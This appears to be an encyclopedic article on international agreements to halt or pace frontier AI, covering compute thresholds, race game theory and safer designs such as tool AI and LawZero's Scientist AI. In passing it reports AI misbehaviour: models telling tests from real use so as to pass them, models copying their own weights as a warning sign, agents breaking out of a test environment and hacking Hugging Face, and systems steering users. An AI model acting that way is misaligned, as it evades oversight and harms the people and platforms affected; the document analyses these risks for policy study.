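# Global coordination to prevent the development of unsafe advanced AI

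## What an agreement to stop unsafe AI would do

An agreement to stop unsafe AI is a promise among companies, governments or both not to build AI systems beyond a stated limit until somebody knows how to make such systems safe. Nobody had concluded a binding agreement by December 2026. Proposals range from a draft treaty between the United States and China to a scheme under which rival companies would each hold back at the same measured thresholds. Supporters think that AI systems may soon escape human control or help someone kill very large numbers of people. Opponents answer that the danger is speculative, or that rivals would cheat while honest parties gave up real benefits.

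### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network by feeding it examples and using an automatic procedure to adjust the weights slightly whenever it makes a mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey by more than 100 experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model on this data, running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers usually measure progress at this stage by the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan,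 chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress text. A model with a lower loss predicts text better.

In the next stage, post-training, engineers refine the raw model, chiefly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Human raters judge the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, software checks the answers automatically. At this stage, the model learns to write working code and to behave like an assistant. Many models now also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra computing power with each use.

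A developer can then turn the model into an agent, an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by acting in the world with little human direction. The developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and lets it plan, act and look at the results in a loop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can handle, found that an earlier Claude model could work for at least 16 hours. This was near the upper end of what METR's tests could measure.

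Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's dataset *Notable AI models* counts pretraining and later fine-tuning together. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. However, about half of those models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no training compute figure.

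### Which ingredients an agreement can restrict

An agreement could try to restrict chips, data, algorithms or finished weights, but most proposals start with chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips are easier to control because large clusters are hard to hide, owners can keep others from using them, they can be counted, and very few firms can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation behind the draft treaty with China, identifies the tightest bottlenecks in its *Summary*: NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML builds. Algorithms and weights have no such bottlenecks, because anyone who has them can copy them with almost no effort.

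This control over hardware could weaken. Countries could build their own chip industries, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which models run inside it. Training is also becoming more efficient. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less. The 10²⁶ figure is roughly a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for any agreement that relies on counting compute, since clusters too small for anyone to watch might soon be enough for dangerous models. Another member replied that McCandlish had spoken only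 of most Claude models, so the strongest may well have used more. Even if they did, compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

### What counts as unsafe

Such an agreement would treat a system as unsafe unless its developer can show that it will stay under human control and resist catastrophic misuse. A system that would have done no harm could therefore still count as unsafe. Some products have already failed this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

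It is hard to show that an AI model is safe. Developers produce a model's weights through training rather than writing them by hand, and nobody can tell from the weights why the model made a given choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft. Developers therefore rely on tests. But models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a model that behaves well only when tested would pass.

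People who want a halt worry about different dangers. In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. According to the expert survey, which used evidence from before December 2025, the systems of that time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In misuse, an AI system does what a person asks, and that person wants to cause harm, for example by attacking a power grid or culturing a pathogen. AI could also lead to conflict between states. A government that expects a rival's AI to undermine its nuclear deterrent has a reason to strike first, and it might bomb a data centre to stop a project it fears.

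A remedy for one danger of advanced AI can leave another untouched. A perfectly obedient system would remove the danger of losing control, but a terrorist could still use it, and it might make war more likely because its owner would gain so much from having it first. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly to prevent loss of control, which they regard as the irreversible danger, but they expect some governments to support one to protect stability or jobs.

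### Four kinds of restraint

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It owns 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so pretraining will take about 87 days. Afterwards, the company intends to use reinforcement learning to turn the model into an agent that does AI research by itself.

A halt is an agreed stop, temporary or permanent, to AI development beyond a stated limit. If the limit is a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in MIRI's draft, the company would not be allowed to start its training run, because its chips would pass the threshold in about seven hours. It could still sell its existing models.

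Pacing slows development without stopping it. Suppose the parties agree that the largest training run may at most double each year, and the largest so far used 10²⁶ FLOP. The company may then train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year and carry out its original plan the next. Every developer reaches the same point later, so the benefit depends on what safety researchers and governments do with the extra time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for pacing, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out what outsiders might track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated.

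A ban on one kind of system allows large training runs but forbids a particular result. The best-known proposal of this kind is a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence (an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, including AI research) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. If the parties banned self-directed AI researchers, the company could finish all 87 days of pretraining and sell the result as a medical adviser or a coding assistant, but it would have to leave out the last step, which would make the system a self-directed researcher. This arrangement is attractive to industry but hard to inspect, because the forbidden step comes after the part of the work that is easiest to see.

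Under a conditional commitment, the company starts the run and promises to stop if a warning sign appears, such as the model trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer during a test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something of this form in November 2026. According to Kaplan, each company would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Both men present this as a way to pace frontier development, but for the hypothetical company it would work as a conditional stop. The loss might fall to the limit on day 60, for example, and the chips would then sit idle until the monitoring was good enough. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever the model gained in that later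 stage.

The conditional commitment is the easiest of the four to sign because it requires the least of a party today. It also depends the most on the tests, since it stops development only if they detect a warning sign.

### Who would have to agree, and how far the followers trail

An agreement to stop unsafe AI would have to include the companies that develop advanced models. In the United States, these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the makers of the strongest models. The US and Chinese governments would also have to agree, since only a state can compel a company that refuses. So would chip firms and the owners of data centres. About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to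 *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, so the two governments have legal authority over roughly four-fifths of the hardware.

If only the leaders stopped, they would delay the most advanced AI by about as long as the followers needed to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of that time, dated 3 December 2026. For the best models whose weights anyone can download, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has widened by a day every day since.

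Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's index of general capability shows Chinese models of all kinds trailing American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For hacking and cyber defence, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best downloadable model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found only a 2.7% difference in score between the top American and Chinese models, but that does not translate directly into time. Three to seven months is a fair summary of the public record.

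机器之心 reported that Anthropic's own charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above the company's best public one. The leaders' true advantage may therefore be larger than any of these estimates, unless the followers are also holding back their best work.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Catching up is easier than going further, however. Followers can train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation, but this cannot by itself make their models better than the one they copy. If the leaders stopped, the followers would reach the same point and then have to make further advances on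 their own.

### Three linked questions

Much of the dispute over these agreements concerns safer designs, which are AI systems with built-in limits on their generality, autonomy or power that make them less likely to escape human control. One example is tool AI, which answers questions or does bounded tasks and leaves goals and actions to people. The dispute covers whether safer designs make an agreement easier or harder to reach, why developers build more powerful alternatives anyway, and whether it is better to stop early, while the systems are weaker, or late, when the danger is clearer.

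The questions are linked because a safer design changes both what a party gives up by stopping and how dangerous it is to continue. In a made-up example that ignores rivals, a country values the most powerful system it could build at 100 and the safer system that a halt would let it keep at 40, so it would give up 60 by stopping. It estimates that continuing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. That expected loss of 100 exceeds the 60 it would give up, so it should stop. Now engineers improve the safer design until it is worth 80. The country would give up only 20 by stopping, and an agreement looks easier. But the country may also conclude from the improvements that the chance of catastrophe has dropped to 1%. The expected loss is then 10, less than the 20 it would give up, so it continues. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the risk actually fell.

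Every number in the example also changes as AI advances, so timing matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive proof may leave their societies exposed. Developers still face the 20-point gap between the safer system and the most powerful one. This gap is the performance penalty, meaning the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up by choosing the safer design. A developer who expects a rival to build the more powerful system has a strong reason to build it first.

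## Why companies and states keep building more powerful systems

Companies and states keep building more powerful AI largely because each expects to lose out if it stops and others continue. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this fear makes a race unavoidable and when an agreement could end it.

### The same prizes, two different games

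In a made-up example, two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose whether to race towards a very powerful AI or to halt. If a disaster happens, both get 0. If no disaster happens, a player who races alone gets 1 and the one who halts gets 0.2, while two racers get 0.5 each. If both halt, there is no risk of disaster and each gets 0.6.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% with one racer and 30% with two. If the other player halts, racing gives an expected 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and halting gives 0.6. If the other player races, racing gives an expected 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and halting gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.35, although both would prefer the 0.6 from a joint halt. This kind of situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

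Now raise the chances of disaster to 50% and 60% and leave everything else alone.

| Outcome for a player | Disaster chance 20% or 30% | Disaster chance 50% or 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both halt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Left behind | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A player who expects the other to halt now prefers to halt as well, since 0.6 beats 0.5. A player who expects the other to race still prefers to race, since 0.2 beats 0.1. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to halt if it is confident that the other will too. With these numbers, halting is the better choice if a player thinks the other is more than 50% likely to halt. Inspections could provide that confidence. They would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who knew the other would halt would still race. An agreement there also needs penalties or rewards.

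The prizes are identical in both columns, so the players' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are playing. If one player believes the lower chances of disaster, it will race whatever the other does. If the other believes the higher chances, it will expect this and race too, because racing gives it 0.2 and holding back gives it 0.1. One confident player is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other expects that race to end in disaster 60% of the time.

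Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in a fuller model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad losing control must seem, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause. When it seems only slightly bad, both race. When it seems worse, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and when it seems very bad, both pause even without that trust. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake. States are most likely to be forced into a race when they are nearly level. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement against superintelligence, but the paper acknowledges that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

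*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they fear coming second and the catastrophe would hit everyone. The disagreement depends partly on how much danger one more racer adds. If a rival will run the same risk anyway, holding back makes a player little safer. In the illustration, however, a second racer who raised the chance of disaster from 50% to more than 80% would do better to halt, even if the rival raced.

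### Skimping on safety to finish first

A developer can also improve its chance of winning the race by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this incentive. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI succeeds; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

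A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The next step in the model is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

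Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
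| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose by cutting corners on safety and more to gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms also shifts its resources towards speed. In the 2013 model, however, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

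Greater enmity between teams increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. Information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, although at low enmity and low μ, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own.

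The paper suggests merging teams, building trust and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety improves performance only slightly. However, it assumes that teams choose only once and that one team wins everything, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can respond to one another.

### When a laggard gambles, and when rivals slow down

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rival states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, they can deploy the version they have or wait. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. This danger disappears once a state has fully mastered the technology, so waiting can be worthwhile.

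A laggard gambles when it is hostile enough to its rival and capable enough for its cruder version to have a decent chance of success. It waits if it is only moderately hostile or is hopelessly far behind. The draft compares this to a running race, where a runner far behind gives up and one level with the leader has too much to lose by cheating, but one slightly behind may cut a corner. If the laggard would otherwise gamble, its catching up reduces the danger.

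Chinese developers trail American ones by some months on most measures, which seems close enough that they would gamble to win. Whether they would depends on how bad their government thinks an American victory would be, and that cannot be determined from the model.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can backfire. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states deploy their most powerful versions of the technology whenever the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both can hold back until they understand it better. A modest safety improvement that moved the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Large improvements still reduce the overall risk, and so do improvements to a technology that states would deploy anyway.

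In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a position similar to that of competing companies and states, and analysed 338 participants in two-player races. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but players chose the unsafe option about as often at 90% as at 60%. A separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

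Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind. The effect of being behind was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that those who are behind gamble, but stronger support to the idea that recklessness spreads from one player to the other.

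*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, which makes it the most useful test of the older results. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, pacing is stable but racing is not. These three cases roughly correspond to the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and a game in which neither firm wants an all-out race.

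The firms in the model must weigh faster profit growth against the risk of disaster. Suppose, for example, that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and by 6% if both paced themselves by keeping to the safety threshold. Both would do better by pacing if racing brought an effective risk of disaster above 4% a year, the difference between the two growth rates. However, both may race even when they would gain from pacing together, because neither wants to fall behind.

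The two models seem to disagree about whether information makes competition safer. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, competition is safest when teams lack information about capabilities. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they may cut corners because of what they know but cannot use it to respond to a rival who cheats. The newer result is the better guide to an agreement, which would last for years and whose members could respond to one another. Hidden capabilities are also a practical problem, and Anthropic's unreleased models are an example.

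### What companies gain by continuing

Companies keep building more powerful systems mostly for commercial reasons. A company's revenue depends on how its AI systems compare with others, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The model's firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they also counted some of the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Governments therefore have a reason to intervene even if companies judge their own interests perfectly.

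The companies describe the problem in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to limit the pace of AI, according to a report by the American news site Axios, relayed by 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”*. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him within a day.

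Investors in AI companies have reasons to oppose the restraint that the companies' leaders have called for. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI shares fell in the week of the leaders' appeals. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, but Anthropic went ahead. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, less than ten weeks after Amodei's appeal. It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day.

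Capital spending also gives governments a reason to let AI development continue. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurt AI companies could affect the whole economy. A government that halted AI would have to accept some of that damage.

Some critics doubt that the companies calling for a safety slowdown are sincere. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks*, a 2026 article in Global Times, argues that the American companies want to protect their market dominance, and notes that they were still adding computing power and preparing new models. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an obvious interest in this reading, but American critics have also warned that regulation could protect established firms. The evidence fits either motive, and a leading company could have both if it sincerely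 feared the technology and also profited from a rule that stopped others from catching up. An agreement can work with mixed motives as long as outsiders can check whether the companies keep to it.

### What states fear

States want revenue too, but they also fear for their security. They are already pursuing AI for cyberwarfare, autonomous drones and intelligence analysis. Some analysts worry that more advanced systems could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a missile shield with no gaps, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to defeat such attempts. But a government may keep building more powerful systems even if it thinks this threat to its nuclear deterrent is unlikely, because the deterrent is so important to it.

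The US government could order every American company to slow down at once, so that none would fall behind the others by doing so, but there is no authority above states that can give the same order to the United States and China.

American politicians often cite China as a reason to keep building more powerful AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead. President Donald Trump has put it more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches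 people at most mental work.

The strongest argument for racing is that being ahead leaves time for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States were well ahead, it could use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. If the leader is more careful than its rivals, this is a serious reason not to let them catch up.

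Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepted American terms or lost a conflict without intolerable damage. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares about this. A national monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power at home. These objections are strong, but they do not show that the United States would be safer if it stopped alone, and Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against that option.

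### How far the race is a matter of belief

The usual case for racing assumes that someone else is racing too, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*. In an assurance game, this assumption can be self-fulfilling. If each government expects the other to race, both will race, even if both would prefer to stop.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public effort by China to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative of a race. American policy has also been inconsistent with a race, because the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to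 China under certain conditions. But if American leaders keep talking about a race, China may feel compelled to join one.

Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. An American official could reasonably worry about this, although one company's plan does not establish what the Chinese government wants. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed, in turn, saw American calls for a slowdown as another attempt to contain China.

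Better information about each other's plans could keep two rivals from racing, but only if both think the danger is high enough. A government that expects to win safely has a reason to race even when it knows its rival has stopped.

### Whether warnings will come in time

Some cooperation problems become easier to solve as the damage mounts. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) gives the example of overfishing. At first, each fishing fleet gains by taking more than its share. But as the fish disappear, the fleets gain less by cheating and everyone can see the damage, so they have more reason to cooperate. act65 expects something similar with climate change.

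The paper argues that with advanced AI, the benefits of defecting come quickly and do not shrink with use, and an early leader may even extend its advantage. The harm may stay hidden inside a company until it is too late. In the most pessimistic version, the first to succeed locks in its position, so nobody gets another chance to cooperate.

AI differs from climate change less than this suggests, since burning coal also brings immediate profits and does much of its harm later. The more important difference is whether people get a convincing warning before the worst damage. One warning came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin names this as one cause of the shift in public opinion before the September appeals. Visible failures can evidently change people's minds about AI, but Anthropic's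 share sale shows that concern does not by itself stop the spending.

The post also gives an argument against its own case. A racer benefits from winning only if its AI does what the racer wants, and racing makes that less likely. If both sides believed this, defecting would look much less attractive, and the prisoner's dilemma could become an assurance game.

### Three dangers, and the case for joint safety research

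Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. Either country could lose, and the race could cause a war. Both could also lose control of the AI, because a race leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new. It gives even a country that expects to win a reason to reconsider racing, since the winner could be the one that loses control.

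Despite this, the paper is doubtful about restricting AI. It questions whether countries could verify an agreement and whether they would accept the monitoring it required. It also expects better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. That last objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a halt of a few years, during which building superintelligence might still require large clusters of chips.

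Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which they think could succeed even if other efforts fail. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing might also reassure a rival, and it does not require a treaty. If one country found a way to keep advanced AI under control, others would probably copy it.

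The game-theory models support this only in part. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can. Stafford and colleagues point to the risk that a partial improvement will persuade a cautious state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Joint research is worth doing because its costs are low and a real solution would help everyone, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement. Developers would also have to use the solution, and they may be reluctant if it makes their systems slower or less capable than a rival's.

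## Safer designs and the pressure to exceed them

Researchers have proposed several safer designs that developers could build instead of increasingly capable agents. Each design is slower, less free to act, or limited in some other way, and a rival developer can win customers by removing that limit.

### Systems that leave the acting to people

The simplest safer design answers questions and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this design in 2011, calling it tool AI and comparing it to Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. In a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, Karnofsky explains that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would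 most increase some quantity, such as a company's profit. The tool then summarises the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action.

Leaving out the execution step should reduce risk because a person can veto a harmful plan. Karnofsky also thought such a program would have no reason to deceive anyone, since its instructions are only to calculate and display.

Gwern doubts that this is enough protection. People check a system's answers less as they come to trust it, and a summary may omit the most important drawback. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also warned that a question-answering system might steer its users towards easy questions, or influence events to make them easier to predict. Even a perfectly honest system could help its owner seize power.

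Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, defines tool AI more broadly in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), as anything that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This includes self-driving cars, which act without asking permission but only on a bounded task. Tegmark would allow every tool that meets national safety standards. If he is right that more general systems would currently add little to what tools can deliver, the performance penalty for using only tools is small.

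### A collection of narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, wanted to keep general capability without putting it all in one system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, translates a text and then stops. It could contain a great deal of knowledge about physics, history and psychology. But if its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will do worse in training whenever it uses computation for anything except translating.

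Several services can combine to do a larger job, such as designing a spacecraft. One turns the client's wishes into a rough concept, another turns the concept into technical specifications, and a third generates designs and tests them in simulation. Independent systems then check for faults. Drexler's proposal leaves out the single system that pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself. Separate development services, guided by people, produce any new capabilities. This arrangement should reduce risk because a system with a short, bounded task gains nothing from preserving itself or acquiring resources, and because developers can test each component separately.

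Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Several services working together might behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Advanced services would also make general agents easier to build, and he expects somebody to build them unless others prevent it.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). The system has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build a safe superintelligence. Companies could use it as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent proposes to do and blocks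 dangerous actions.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain its strategy in *The Scientist AI*. They argue that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). LawZero wants to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a more detailed design. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on a certain day", and outputs the probability that the statement is true. LawZero tries to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals by labeling measurements and proven results in its training data as facts and everything else only as something a particular person said. The Predictor should then learn from threats only that somebody made them, whereas an ordinary language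 model trained on many threats learns to write them.

LawZero also requires that no training signal depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. Without this rule, a system might learn to make its own forecasts come true. For example, its prediction that a bank will fail could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which would make the bank fail. Causing a bank run would not improve the Predictor's score, because engineers score it only against a fixed set of data.

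An honest predictor could still help someone make a poison. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before showing the user this number, the system estimates how likely serious harm would be if it showed the number and if it didn't. In the example, releasing the answer carries a 30% chance of harm, so the system withholds it.

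Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026), LawZero announced a mathematical framework to support the design. LawZero acknowledges that some of the assumptions would benefit from empirical testing.

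The project started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and in September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in public money from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Anthropic raised hundreds of times as much in its share sale two months later.

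### Proofs of safety

Another approach is to let a powerful AI act only when it can prove that the action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that this requires. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

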